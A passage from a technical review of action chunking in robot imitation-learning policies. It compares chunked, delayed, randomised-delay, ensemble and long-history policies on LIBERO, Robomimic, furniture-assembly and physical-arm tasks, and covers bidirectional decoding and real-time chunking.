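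gap at t + 1 ≤ 0.8 × (gap at t) + 0.8^d × (gap at t − d).

The error shrinks once 0.8^d is below 0.2, which requires a delay d of at least eight steps. The proof for chunks needed 17 steps in the same case. So contraction does not give chunking a clear advantage over delay either.

The weaker assumption fits these benchmarks better. In the LIBERO and Robomimic experiments, each command is a movement relative to the gripper's current position, so two grippers that start apart stay apart when given the same commands. Lazzati and colleagues checked this on one recording of Robomimic's Square task. The gripper's position followed the commanded movements a few steps late, except at a few moments, mostly when it touched an object.

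### Where a fixed delay is not enough

On Robomimic, a fixed delay did not match chunking. Lazzati and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four tasks, using 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and exact object positions instead of images. The table gives success rates on both benchmarks. For Robomimic, the chunking and fixed-delay results are for the best length they tried.

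| Task | Single-step (%) | Chunked (%) | Fixed delay (%) | Randomised delays (%) | Averaged predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

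The gap between delayed policies and action chunking is largest on Tool Hang, the high-precision insertion task. A policy with a two-step delay scored 51.6 per cent, and one with a four-step delay scored 36.1 per cent. Action chunking scored 65.2 per cent with chunks of five actions and 75.2 per cent with chunks of ten, even though half of the actions in a chunk of ten are based on observations at least five steps old.

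To explain the difference, Lazzati and colleagues propose that a chunked policy acts as an implicit ensemble. An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors, and it is often more accurate than its members because they make different mistakes. For example, if the right value is 10 and two predictors give 9 and 12, their squared errors are 1 and 4, but the squared error of their mean, 10.5, is 0.25.

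A network that predicts 20 actions at once is in effect 20 predictors, each of which predicts the current action from an observation of a different age, from 0 to 19 steps old. A robot executing full chunks uses the 20 predictors in turn, so their different errors may partly cancel as the movements add up. A policy with a fixed delay uses the same predictor every time, so it may push the gripper off in the same direction at each step.

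The first test of the idea measured prediction accuracy. With 30 demonstrations per Robomimic task, averaging the network's predictions from successive observations gave a lower error than the chunked policy and was nearly as accurate as an ensemble of five separately trained networks. A fixed delay of the right length also gave a lower error than the chunked policy, so an inability to represent the demonstrator's habits does not explain why fixed delays did worse on the robot.

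The main test was the randomised-delay policy. At each step, the robot picks a random delay between zero and nine steps, gives the network the observation from that many steps ago, and executes the action predicted for the present. The robot follows no coherent plan and still makes a decision at every step, but over time it uses ten of the learned predictors. This policy scored 71.8 per cent on Tool Hang, 20 points above the best fixed delay, and came within 3.4 points of chunking on every task in the table.

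On Tool Hang, picking one prediction at random scored 71.8 per cent, while averaging the predictions scored 42.2. This does not fit the ensemble account perfectly, because if the benefit came from more accurate predictions, averaging should work at least as well as random picking. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomisation itself is critical, but they do not show why. Unlike a fixed delay, the randomised policy also sometimes acts on a fresh observation, which may matter during an insertion.

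### Five networks instead of one

An explicit ensemble gives clearer evidence, because the network can vary while the delay stays fixed. Lazzati and colleagues trained five networks on the same data from different random starting weights. At each step, the robot either averages their actions or picks one network at random.

On Tool Hang, with a fixed delay of two steps, picking among the five networks raised success from 51.6 to 84.9 per cent. Every action was based on an observation of the same age, so fresher observations cannot explain this gain. Combining the five networks with chunking gave the highest scores on several tasks:

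| Task | One chunked network (%) | Five chunked networks (%) | Five delayed networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 89.2 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Square | 85.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| Transport | 12.6 | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Tool Hang | 75.2 | 87.6 | 84.9 |

The best way to combine the networks varied by task. On Tool Hang, random picking beat averaging for every chunk length and delay. On Transport, averaging five chunked networks scored 41.5 per cent and random picking scored 22.8. The table reports the better of the two, which slightly overstates the ensembles' performance. Training takes five times as long, but random picking runs only one network at each step.

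Lazzati and colleagues did not report results for an ensemble of single-step policies, so we cannot tell how far ensembling alone would close the remaining gap between single-step policies and chunking.

The networks were also weak on some tasks. On Transport, chunking reached only 12.6 per cent, whereas Diffusion Policy's transformer had reached 84. The denoiser was a multilayer perceptron, a type of network that had sharply lowered success in Yuan's tests. An ensemble may help less when each network is already good.

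Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* to train language models for long tasks. Their agents learn to forecast several future actions but act one step at a time.

### A physical arm and larger models

On a physical Franka arm, Lazzati and colleagues tested three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting sushi in a cup. They collected 50 demonstrations per task and sent the arm 15 commands a second. Each method had 50 attempts from the same starting positions, with chunk lengths and delays fixed in advance.

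On LIBERO, single-step policies did poorly. A fixed observation delay did better but did not generally match chunks of ten actions, whereas randomised delays matched or exceeded them. As on Robomimic, matching the performance of chunking did not require executing chunks, but it did require varying the delay.

Because the arm cannot stay perfectly still while the network computes, the robot began computing each action one step early to avoid pausing at every step. This added a delay of one step to every policy, including the single-step one.

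The pattern is weaker in a large pretrained model. Lazzati and colleagues tested a published version of π0.5, a successor to the vision-language-action model π0, that had been fine-tuned on LIBERO. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks it scored 92.5 per cent with single actions, 97.5 with chunks of ten and 98.5 with a delay of five steps. On LIBERO-Object the figures were 91.2, 99.2 and 97.8.

The smaller diffusion policies scored 62.7 and 59.8 per cent with single actions on the same two groups. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly because the developers had removed pauses from the demonstrations. That would support the view that pauses cause much of the trouble for single-step policies, but the larger model also had far more pretraining.

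*When One Step Is Enough* (2026) tested several vision-language-action models on LIBERO and on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. For all but one model, predicting again after every action did no better than executing more actions per prediction, even when the policy used more computing steps for each chunk. The study did not test delayed policies, so it cannot separate the effect of using older observations from the effect of making fewer decisions.

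### Few demonstrations and slow commands

The advantage of chunking over single actions shrinks as data grows. On LIBERO, it was 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task, 31 with 25 and 20 with 50. The delayed policy's advantage shrank in a similar way. The experiment stopped at 50, so it doesn't show whether the gap would close with more data.

Several conclusions may hold only for small datasets. One is that ensembling helps, since networks trained on few recordings differ more in their mistakes. Another is that policies given a long history of observations perform much worse than delayed ones. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with their length, so a small dataset can barely cover them. Zeng and colleagues, using larger datasets, reach a different conclusion about long histories.

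More recordings would not remove the ambiguity of a pause, and the theorems depend on dataset size only through ε.

The command rate also limits delayed policies. All the reported experiments ran at 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could not replicate the success of chunking. Performance improved considerably when Lazzati and colleagues treated every five consecutive commands as one action, which lowered the effective rate to between 10 and 20 a second.

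Their explanation is that people adjust visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times a second, so at 50 commands a second, several consecutive commands belong to one human decision. A policy that chooses each command separately can break up a movement the demonstrator made as a whole. Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT on ALOHA arms that ran at 50 commands a second, so a simple delay might not have replaced chunking there.

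## Furniture assembly with scripted and human demonstrators

Lazzati and colleagues studied recordings of people, so they had to infer from prediction errors how much the demonstrators relied on the past. Zeng and colleagues instead varied the demonstrator, training the same diffusion policy on recordings from people, programs with memory, and programs without memory, and measured how the best execution horizon changed. They argue that executing long chunks mainly compensates for giving policies too little history to copy people.

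### Three demonstrators, one policy

The main task is a simulated version of a furniture-assembly benchmark. A robot arm pushes a table top into a corner, picks up a table leg, inserts it and screws it in. The policy receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, along with the gripper's pose, velocity and width, and it sends ten commands a second. In the main comparison the context length is always 2 and the prediction horizon always 15, and only the recordings differ. Three demonstrators supplied 200 each:

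- **A person** steered the arm with a hand-held 3D controller.
- **A Markovian script** works through the assembly in stages. It chooses its stage from the present and previous states and moves the gripper towards a target for that stage. The policy also receives two observations, so it has everything the script uses.
- **A non-Markovian script** is the same program with hidden habits. It shifts its targets by small amounts that it draws at the start of each episode. It waits for up to 16 steps before moving on to the next stage. Before it picks up or inserts the leg, it makes up to three realignment movements of up to ten steps each. Neither the length of the wait nor the number of realignments shows in the images.

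The two scripts share one basic program, so a difference between their results should come from the hidden habits. A difference between a person and a script is harder to interpret, because people also differ from programs in speed and variety. The other three tasks allow only the comparison between a person and a script.

| Task | Commands per second | Recordings per demonstrator | Markovian demonstrator |
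|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 10 | 200 | Script |
| Push-T | 10 | 300 | Policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| Gear insertion | 30 | 200 | Script with a little noise in its actions |
| Kitchen | 12.5 | 581 | Script that receives the order of the subtasks |

In Kitchen, the demonstrator may complete any four of seven subtasks in any order. Zeng and colleagues drew the order before each scripted episode and gave it to the policy as an extra input. Without that input, the script's actions would have depended on information the policy did not have.

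The reported result for each execution horizon is the best of five saved versions of the network, each run for 500 attempts. The error bars cover chance variation across those 500 attempts but not variation between training runs.

### Success against execution horizon

With human recordings, the policies on all four tasks did poorly at short execution horizons, best at an intermediate one and worse again at long ones. Success peaked at six actions (0.6 seconds) on the furniture task and at four or five on Push-T. With Markovian recordings, the policies did best when the robot executed one action per prediction, and success fell almost steadily as the horizon grew. When Zeng and colleagues added the hidden habits to the furniture script, the policies again did best at an intermediate horizon.

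This counts against the view that chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error. A policy trained on Markovian recordings also makes small errors and drifts into unfamiliar states, so single-step execution should fail here too if drift were the main reason it fails elsewhere.

The steady fall also means that fresh observations help even though nothing in these scenes moves on its own. At long horizons, the furniture policies failed mostly by missing the socket or by continuing to act while the table top slid away from the screw. At short horizons, the robot corrected its aim and these failures became rare. Fresh observations presumably also help policies trained on human demonstrations, but the problems caused by frequent replanning outweigh the benefit.

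The gear result is weaker evidence than the furniture result. Zeng and colleagues added noise to the gear script because perfect insertions would have covered a very narrow set of states, which the policy could easily leave. The noise widened that set, so the Markovian data for this task gave some protection against compounding error. Half of the "human" gear recordings also came from a program that adapts human recordings to new object positions.

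### Loops and changes of plan

Videos of the failures at short horizons fit the explanation. Each movement appeared in the demonstrations, but the sequences made no sense. On the furniture task, the robot hovered over the leg and repeated the approach, or repeatedly aligned the leg with the socket, until time ran out. On Push-T, it jittered between pushing the block to the right and going around to push it upwards. In Kitchen, one robot reached for the light switch, swerved towards a knob and hit something.

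The cause is the same ambiguity as in the pause over the mug, where near-identical images call for different actions. Suppose a demonstrator holds still for ten steps and then moves on. The next action is "wait" after nine of the ten images and "go" after one, so a short-context policy that imitated the demonstrator perfectly would move on with probability 0.1 at each step. It would wait ten steps on average, and in about 4 per cent of cases it would still be waiting after 30 steps.

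A policy that copied the demonstrators perfectly would usually get through a pause, if a little erratically, but trained policies do worse. Zeng and colleagues observe that a policy that completes a loop once tends to repeat it many times. They attribute this to an earlier finding by Pan and colleagues that diffusion policies learn sharp functions of the observation instead of the demonstrators' full range of behaviour. If the image barely changes and the network's output for it is nearly fixed, the robot may stay paused indefinitely.

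A policy can move in a loop even if no demonstrator ever did. One recording might take the leg from above the socket to a point on its left, and another might take it from the left back to above the socket. Both movements make sense in context, but a policy that receives only two frames can alternate between them repeatedly.

Executing actions in chunks helps in two ways. A robot that replans every six steps has about a one in six chance of replanning at any particular ambiguous moment. A chunk longer than the loop also moves the robot past the point where it would have turned back. Chunking does not remove the ambiguity, so the robot can still make the wrong choice if it replans at such a moment.

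### Two attempts to reduce compounding error

Zeng and colleagues tested how much compounding error matters on the furniture task by reducing it in two ways and checking whether the best horizon changed. If short horizons fail because of compounding error, reducing it should help them most.

They first varied the number of scripted recordings between 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. More recordings cover more of the states that a drifting robot reaches. With 100 Markovian recordings, the best execution horizon was 4, so chunks helped the policy even though its demonstrator had no hidden memory. With 200 or more, the best horizon was 1. For both scripts, adding further recordings tilted the curve only slightly towards shorter horizons.

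The second method was human-gated DAgger, in which a person steps in when the robot gets into trouble. Zeng and colleagues used a partly automated version in simulation:

1. They ran the policy until it had failed 50 times.
2. A person marked the step at which each failed episode first went wrong.
3. The simulator returned to that step, and the script completed the task from there.
4. They added 40 successful corrections to the data and trained the policy further.

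They repeated this for three rounds, separately for each script and execution horizon (1, 3, 6, 10 and 15). One person marked all 1,500 failures.

The curve shifted slightly towards shorter horizons for the Markovian script but did not shift noticeably for the non-Markovian one. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but the endless realignment and idling continued. Because the corrections came from a script with the same hidden pauses and counts, the policy could not learn from them when to stop waiting, and they may have made the ambiguity worse.

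The second test shows that corrections cannot replace missing information. It is less informative about how much of the original failure came from drift, because hovering and drift can cause each other. A robot that hovers for too long may drift into a position that no recording covers, and a robot that has drifted may start to hover.

Zeng and colleagues also injected noise into the non-Markovian script as it ran, following the method of Zhang and colleagues. Some settings raised success at very short and very long horizons, but the results did not clearly shift towards short ones. They do not treat this as a clean test, because the noise can obscure the script's intended behavior and makes the later actions of a chunk harder to predict.

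Other results in the same paper suggest that drift still plays a part. On Push-T, a different network trained on the same human recordings with the same context length did much better with single actions, although its best horizon was still four or five. Policies also did best at short horizons when training stopped earlier. A study that tests only the last saved version of a network may therefore understate how well single-step execution can work.

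### Giving the policy more history

If short-context policies need chunks because they lack information, a longer history should remove the need. Zeng and colleagues trained furniture policies on 200 human recordings with context lengths of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 frames. As the context grew, the best execution horizon fell from six actions to one or two. A context of 16 frames covers 1.6 seconds, long enough to include many whole pauses.

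Policies with a long context that executed fewer than four actions still did poorly with 200 recordings from the non-Markovian script, but they became the best policies with 1,000. Those with contexts of 12 to 20 frames and execution horizons below 4 reached 93.2 per cent, against 90.6 per cent for the best short-context policy, which executed six actions.

That lead is small. With 500 attempts each, the 95 per cent intervals overlap (about 91 to 95 and about 88 to 93), and the higher figure is the best of several combinations of settings. The safer conclusion is that a reactive policy with enough history and data can match one that relies on chunks. Even 20 frames of history do not cover everything the script does, since its realignments can last 30 steps.

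On Push-T, gear insertion and Kitchen, single-action execution also became the best or nearly the best choice once the context was long enough. The Push-T simulator in this comparison modeled contact in more detail than the one in the demonstrator experiments.

The last two tasks used a pair of physical arms that received ten commands a second. In one, the robot had 30 seconds to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle into its cap. In the other, it had to slide a paper slip 73.8 millimetres wide into a plastic bag 76.2 millimetres wide without creasing the slip. The policies learned from 516 recordings of the first task and 540 of the second. The table gives the success rate over 20 attempts, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets.

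| Context length | Execution horizon | One pill (%) | Paper slip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 (30–70) | 60 (39–78) |
| 2 | 4 | 60 (39–78) | 40 (22–61) |
| 2 | 8 | 75 (53–89) | 80 (58–92) |
| 8 | 2 | 90 (70–97) | 85 (64–95) |
| 8 | 4 | 80 (58–92) | 70 (48–86) |
| 8 | 8 | 60 (39–78) | 55 (34–74) |
| 12 | 2 | 75 (53–89) | 75 (53–89) |
| 12 | 4 | 70 (48–86) | 65 (43–82) |
| 12 | 8 | 60 (39–78) | 65 (43–82) |

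With two frames of context, the longest horizon worked best on both tasks. With eight frames, the order reversed, and success fell with each increase in horizon from two actions to eight. The reversal on both tasks is stronger evidence than any single comparison. For the pill, the rise from 10 successes to 18 at a horizon of 2 is larger than chance would usually produce. For the paper slip, the best long-context policy had only one more success than the best short-context policy, 17 against 16. Twelve frames did no better than eight, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to longer inputs needing more data.

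*Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026), a paper on making robot policies faster, cites this work and that of Lazzati and colleagues for the claim that predicting a whole motion works better than predicting one action at a time. The results support a narrower claim, because a delayed policy that uses a single predicted action at each step can also do well, as can a policy with enough history.

### Copying the last action

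Most robot policies receive only one or two frames because researchers expect longer histories to hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues avoided them in ACT because of causal confusion, in which a network relies on a misleading cue, usually the robot's own previous action.

Suppose a recording has 100 steps and the person changes what the arm is doing at only five of them. A network that receives several past frames can infer the last movement and repeat it, which matches the recording at the other 95 steps. On the robot, the arm starts at rest, so the network keeps it at rest. The policy has a low error on the expert's recordings but never begins the task, because it fails at the steps where the action has to change.

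A network with only the current image cannot take this shortcut so easily, because it has to learn from the scene when to move.

Zeng and colleagues argue that larger datasets, more computing power and better networks have made long histories much less risky. For the furniture and gear tasks and both physical tasks, they used what they call a double encoder. One image network processes every frame in the history, and a second, with its own weights, processes only the two most recent. The part of the policy that removes noise from the actions can use both outputs. During training, they hid the second network's output in 30 per cent of examples, so the policy had to learn to use the longer history as well.

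The policy also learns to predict the past actions for its earlier frames. With 20 frames of context and 15 future actions, it predicts 34 actions in total.

The double encoder is at best an indirect answer to causal confusion. Hiding the recent frames helps keep a policy from ignoring its history, but causal confusion comes from using that history wrongly. When Zeng and colleagues removed the second network on the furniture task, the best success rates were similar, and the best execution horizon was still shorter with longer contexts. The main difference was that success varied less across execution horizons with the double encoder, and they do not know why.

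Longer contexts can still hurt performance. In the simulator from the Push-T demonstrator experiments, they lowered success substantially, even with the double encoder. The researchers suspect causal confusion, made worse by plain graphics in which different states look alike. On the furniture task and both physical tasks, long-context policies often did best when training stopped early. On the pill task, the last saved version scored up to 40 points below an earlier one.

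The amount of data probably also explains the disagreement with Lazzati and colleagues, who found that policies with long histories did much worse than delayed ones. They had 50 recordings per task, while most of the successful long-context policies here had at least 200. On the scripted furniture data, even 200 were too few for the shortest horizons.

### The Tool Hang dispute

The Markovian results seem to conflict with the Tool Hang test in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, where executing longer chunks still helped even though the demonstrator was a deterministic policy that received the full state. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations.

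The first explanation is that 50 or 100 recordings were too few, so the learner made large errors and compounding error was unusually severe. Their own furniture test fits this, since the best horizon was 4 with 100 Markovian recordings and 1 with 200. On this explanation, chunks can limit compounding error, and the disagreement is about how much data it takes before the benefit disappears.

Second, Zeng and colleagues report that the demonstrator succeeded in only about 70 per cent of attempts and that the training set kept only the successes. They suggest that this selection made the recorded behaviour non-Markovian. In their own work they also kept only successful episodes, but their Markovian demonstrators succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

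Selection alone seems unlikely to have this effect. If the demonstrator always moves 3 millimetres to the left in a given state, deleting failed episodes removes some examples of that state but doesn't change the recorded action. Selection can matter if the demonstrator acts with some randomness or uses information that the learner lacks. For example, a demonstrator that executes chunks acts on an older observation that the learner may lack, even if no failures are deleted.

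Deleting failures also removes the states that lead up to them, so a learner that drifts into such a state has no example to follow. That would make compounding error worse, so the second explanation is close to the first.

The experiments also use different kinds of actions. The Tool Hang policies commanded positions, which gives the arm the stability that the proof by Zhang and colleagues relies on. In the four simulated tasks here, the policies commanded relative movements or joint velocities, which do not pull a displaced arm back. Chunks should therefore do less to correct errors, which may be another reason a horizon of 1 performs best.

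*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* reports that a small error clearly shrank over 24 steps in 1.4 per cent of the demonstrators' Tool Hang states and clearly grew in 31.3 per cent. These direct measurements may also depend on the type of command, so they leave the question open.

A single experiment on Tool Hang could separate these explanations. It would need a deterministic demonstrator that uses only the state the learner receives and chooses a new action at every step. Researchers would train learners on 50 to 1,000 recordings, once with only successful episodes and once with all episodes, and measure success at each execution horizon.

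If the best horizon fell to 1 as the number of recordings grew, whether training used all episodes or only successes, a shortage of data would be the likely cause. If it fell to 1 with all episodes but stayed above 1 with successes only, the cause would be the selection of episodes. If it stayed above 1 in both cases, chunks would help even with plenty of data and no hidden memory, as the stability argument allows. Repeating the test with relative commands would check this last explanation, because the benefit of chunks should shrink once the controller no longer pulls the gripper back. Neither group reports such an experiment.

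## The cost of acting without looking: execution horizons and moving targets

In the furniture experiments, fresh observations helped even though nothing in the scene moved by itself. When objects do move on their own, a chunk can be out of date before the robot finishes it.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, ran π0.5 on a pair of physical arms at 50 commands a second. Normally, the robot executes 25 of the 50 predicted actions, then stops while the network computes the next chunk. Computing each chunk took 76 milliseconds, and the connection to the network's computer added another 10 to 20, for a total of roughly 90. The table traces one chunk, and its last column adds a cube on a conveyor belt moving at 5 centimetres a second, the fastest belt speed tested in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026).

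| Time since the camera image (ms) | Event | Distance the cube has moved (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Camera takes the image | 0 |
| 90 | Chunk arrives and the arm starts moving | 0.5 |
| 570 | Arm starts the 25th action | 2.9 |
| 590 | Arm stops and the camera takes a new image | 3.0 |
| 680 | First movement that uses the new image | 3.4 |

If someone nudges the cube just after the first image, the arm cannot respond for 680 milliseconds. The arm also stands still for about 15 per cent of the time. Asynchronous execution removes these pauses by computing the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. Larger networks increase the delay. Black and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter model that took 321 milliseconds per prediction, or 16 control steps, even after its developers optimised it for speed.

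### Why the robot cannot simply look more often

Executing fewer actions per chunk lets the robot act on newer observations, but it also makes the robot switch between chunks more often. Suppose the arm is passing above an obstacle and a new chunk goes below it. If the old chunk's next target is 3 centimetres above the obstacle's middle and the new chunk's is 3 centimetres below, the command jumps 6 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, a speed of 3 metres a second. Averaging the two chunks, as temporal ensembling does, sends the arm into the obstacle. A violent jump can also take the robot into states that no recording covers, which can start compounding error.

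The demonstrator's habits are another obstacle. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) used a small artificial task to show how accommodating these habits trades off against reacting to surprises. The demonstrator walks along a line of positions and pauses at the middle one for five steps. The researchers trained policies on these recordings with execution horizons from 1 to 10, and made some forward steps fail at random.

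When no steps failed, an execution horizon of 10 reproduced the demonstrator's pauses exactly. The best horizon was 5 when 20 per cent of steps failed and 1 when 40 per cent failed. A long chunk carries the robot through the pause, but the plan becomes wrong as soon as a step fails.

Liu and colleagues also doubt that chunking reduces compounding error, because the robot cannot correct a deviation in the middle of a chunk. Proofs by Zhang and colleagues and by Lazzati and colleagues show that it does, under their assumptions about the robot's dynamics.

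### Execution horizons for flow policies

*Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji et al., 2026) measured the trade-off on three simulated benchmarks by varying the prediction and execution horizons of flow policies separately. The Robomimic results are averages over three tasks, with 300 episodes per setting. Policies that predicted 64 actions succeeded in 92.0 per cent of episodes when the robot executed 8 or 12 of them, but in 54.1 per cent when it executed all 64. For shorter prediction horizons, the best execution horizon was between 8 and 16 actions.

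On LIBERO, policies that predicted 16, 32 or 64 actions at a time all did best when the robot executed the first 8 before predicting again. Their average success rates were then 79.1, 80.2 and 74.9 per cent, with 500 episodes for each of four groups of tasks at nearly every setting. When the robot executed all 64 predicted actions, the success rate fell to 26.8 per cent. Predicting far ahead therefore did little harm as long as the robot discarded most of the prediction.

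RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, shows the other side of the trade-off. Chen and colleagues ran 50 or 100 episodes per task with policies that always predicted 64 actions.

| Task | Success executing 2 actions (%) | Success executing 4 actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grab a roller | 64 | 86 |
| Place a burger and fries | 44 | 80 |
| Place cans | 2 | 80 |

Success stayed high from about 12 actions onwards. Chen and colleagues trained one policy per prediction horizon, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. When they retrained related policies ten times, the best and worst runs differed by 14 to 17 points in success on one Robomimic task. The drops from 92 to 54 and from 75 to 27 are much larger. They occur without moving objects, so they reflect errors that build up within a long chunk, or the difficulty of predicting so far ahead.

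### Bidirectional decoding: sampling many plans and choosing one

Liu and colleagues wanted the robot to replan at every step without switching between plans. Their method, bidirectional decoding, leaves the trained policy unchanged and spends extra computing time when the robot runs:

1. The policy draws a batch of chunks, 16 in most tests, from the current observation. An earlier, undertrained version of the same policy draws another batch.
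2. The computer measures how far each chunk lies from the plan it chose at the previous step.
3. From each batch, it keeps the three chunks closest to the previous plan as references.
4. It scores every chunk from the trained policy by its distance from the previous plan, plus its distance from the trained policy's references, minus its distance from the undertrained policy's references.
5. The robot executes the first action of the chunk with the lowest score, and the computer stores that chunk for the next step.

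The distance from the previous plan is

L = Σ_j ρ^j ‖a_j − â_j‖,

where a_j is the new chunk's action j steps from now, â_j is the previous plan's action for the same moment, and ρ gives less weight to later steps. Take ρ = 0.5 and a previous plan that passes an obstacle on the left with actions −1, −1, −1. A new chunk of −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 has a distance of 0.175, while +1, +1, +1 has a distance of 3.5. If each sample goes left or right with equal probability, the chance that none of 16 goes left is 1 in 65,536.

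Across seven simulated tasks, the method achieved a relative improvement in success of 32 per cent over executing the first action of a single sample. Liu and colleagues also tested a different policy on Push-T, with noise added to the executed actions.

| How the robot runs the policy | No noise (%) | Moderate noise (%) | Strong noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes chunks, one sample | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
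| Executes chunks, bidirectional decoding | 66.1 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| Replans every step, one sample | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Replans every step, bidirectional decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Without noise, executing a chunk beat replanning with bidirectional decoding by almost ten points, so the method recovers only part of the benefit of chunks. With noise, replanning with bidirectional decoding did better. On a physical robot that had to grasp a cup while someone pulled it on a string, bidirectional decoding succeeded about twice as often as the alternatives, in 20 attempts each.

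This remedy addresses compounding error by letting the robot correct a deviation at the next step instead of at the end of a chunk. However, it can only choose among actions the policy already produces, so it cannot supply a recovery the policy never learned. Preferring chunks close to the previous plan also slows the robot's response when that plan has become wrong, although the comparison between the trained and undertrained policies is meant to offset this. In the Push-T test, the method doubled the computing time, from about 13 to 26 milliseconds.

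### Real-time chunking: fitting the next plan to the present one

Bidirectional decoding discards chunks that do not match the previous plan. Real-time chunking (Black et al.) instead steers a single new chunk towards that plan while the network is denoising it. This method works with any diffusion or flow policy and needs no retraining.

In one example, the network predicts 50 actions at a time, the arm executes 25 of them per round, and a new chunk is ready after a delay of 6 steps. Once the arm has executed 25 actions, the camera takes a new image and the network starts on the next chunk. The arm will execute the next 6 actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the computer treats these 6 as fixed. It also pushes the new chunk to match the old chunk's remaining 19 actions, but less and less strongly, and leaves the new chunk's last 25 actions unconstrained.

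For the 19 actions in between, the weight is

w_i = c_i × (e^{c_i} − 1)/(e − 1), with c_i = (k − n − i)/(k − n − d + 1).

Here k and n are the prediction and execution horizons, d is the delay in steps, and i is an action's index in the new chunk, starting from 0. The seventh action has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth 0.0015.

At each denoising step, the computer estimates the finished chunk from the partly denoised one and calculates its weighted difference from the old plan. It then backpropagates through the network to find the change that would reduce this difference, and adds that correction, up to a limit, to the flow's velocity. When Black and colleagues guided the new chunk to match only the 6 fixed actions, it could still switch plans.

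The first tests of real-time chunking used 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with noise added to the actions and 2,048 episodes per setting. Real-time chunking handled delay best, and its lead over bidirectional decoding widened as the delay grew. Its success always rose as the execution horizon shortened, which suggests that smoother joins between chunks let the robot benefit from frequent feedback. Temporal ensembling did poorly even without delay.

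Black and colleagues compared the methods on physical robots in 480 episodes, ten for each combination of task, method and delay. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Real-time chunking finished more of a task per unit of time than pausing between chunks, though the difference was statistically significant only with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. The added delay did not slow real-time chunking, but the robot that paused became steadily slower. At the same delays, temporal ensembling made the arms shake until their safety stop triggered. Real-time chunking was also faster when the pauses were left out of the timing, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes.

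Real-time chunking addresses delay and jerkiness. It can reduce compounding error indirectly, because pauses and jumps change the arm's motion and can carry it away from the recordings, but it does not teach the policy to recover. The robot also loses some reactivity, because it cannot change the first 6 actions (0.12 seconds) and the old plan still influences the ones after them. The correction raised the network's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) moves the adaptation into training to avoid this added time.

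### Letting the situation set the horizon

With a fixed execution horizon, a robot executes the same number of actions between observations whether it is reaching through empty space or finishing the last centimetre of an insertion. *ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested horizons of 10 to 50 actions on RoboTwin and found that the best one changed with task length and test setting. Several methods from 2026 therefore choose a new horizon for every chunk.

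*Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The policy samples three action chunks, and the world model predicts the outcome of each. For every future step, the method divides the disagreement among the three predicted outcomes by the total predicted change.

Suppose the three chunks would move an object by 10, 11 and 12 millimetres after four steps. The mean squared disagreement is 0.67 and the mean squared movement is 121.7, so the ratio of disagreement to movement is about 0.005. If the movements after eight steps are 5, 20 and 35 millimetres, the ratio is 150/550, or 0.27. The robot uses the chunk whose predicted outcome is closest to the average, and executes its actions up to the point where the ratio starts to rise faster. In the experiments, this was between 4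 and 10 actions.

This method raised π0.5's success rate from 88.1 to 93.5 per cent on 24 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO. But the standard horizon was 5, and fixing it at 8 or 10 gave 92.9 per cent in a smaller test. The method also selected the longest horizon, 10, in about two-thirds of its decisions. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using a longer horizon on average. On two physical tasks with 50 attempts each, average success rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

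*Don't Throw Away the Tail* describes Action Upcycling, a rule that takes less computation and uses only the chunk. After the standard number of actions, the robot continues as long as the planned motion stays smooth. It adds up the sizes of the changes in planned velocity from one step to the next and stops executing the chunk when the sum passes a threshold. If the planned velocities are 2, 2, 2 and −1, the running sum is 0, 0 and 3, so a threshold of 1 would end the chunk before the reversal.

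With π0.5 on LIBERO, Action Upcycling cut predictions per episode from 32.4 to 21.9, while success rose from 96.9 to 97.9 per cent. A fixed horizon of similar average length reached 97.05 per cent, so adapting the horizon added less than a percentage point. On a physical arm, successes increased from 72 to 77 out of 80.

Action Upcycling saves computing but does little about compounding error, since it can only lengthen the time between observations. It also cannot detect that an object has moved, so a smooth plan towards a cube's old position still passes its test. Comparing outcomes predicted by a world model can shorten a chunk before a delicate contact, so the robot has a chance to correct an error there, but the world model also starts from an old image and adds computing time.

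### Moving cubes, cups and cans

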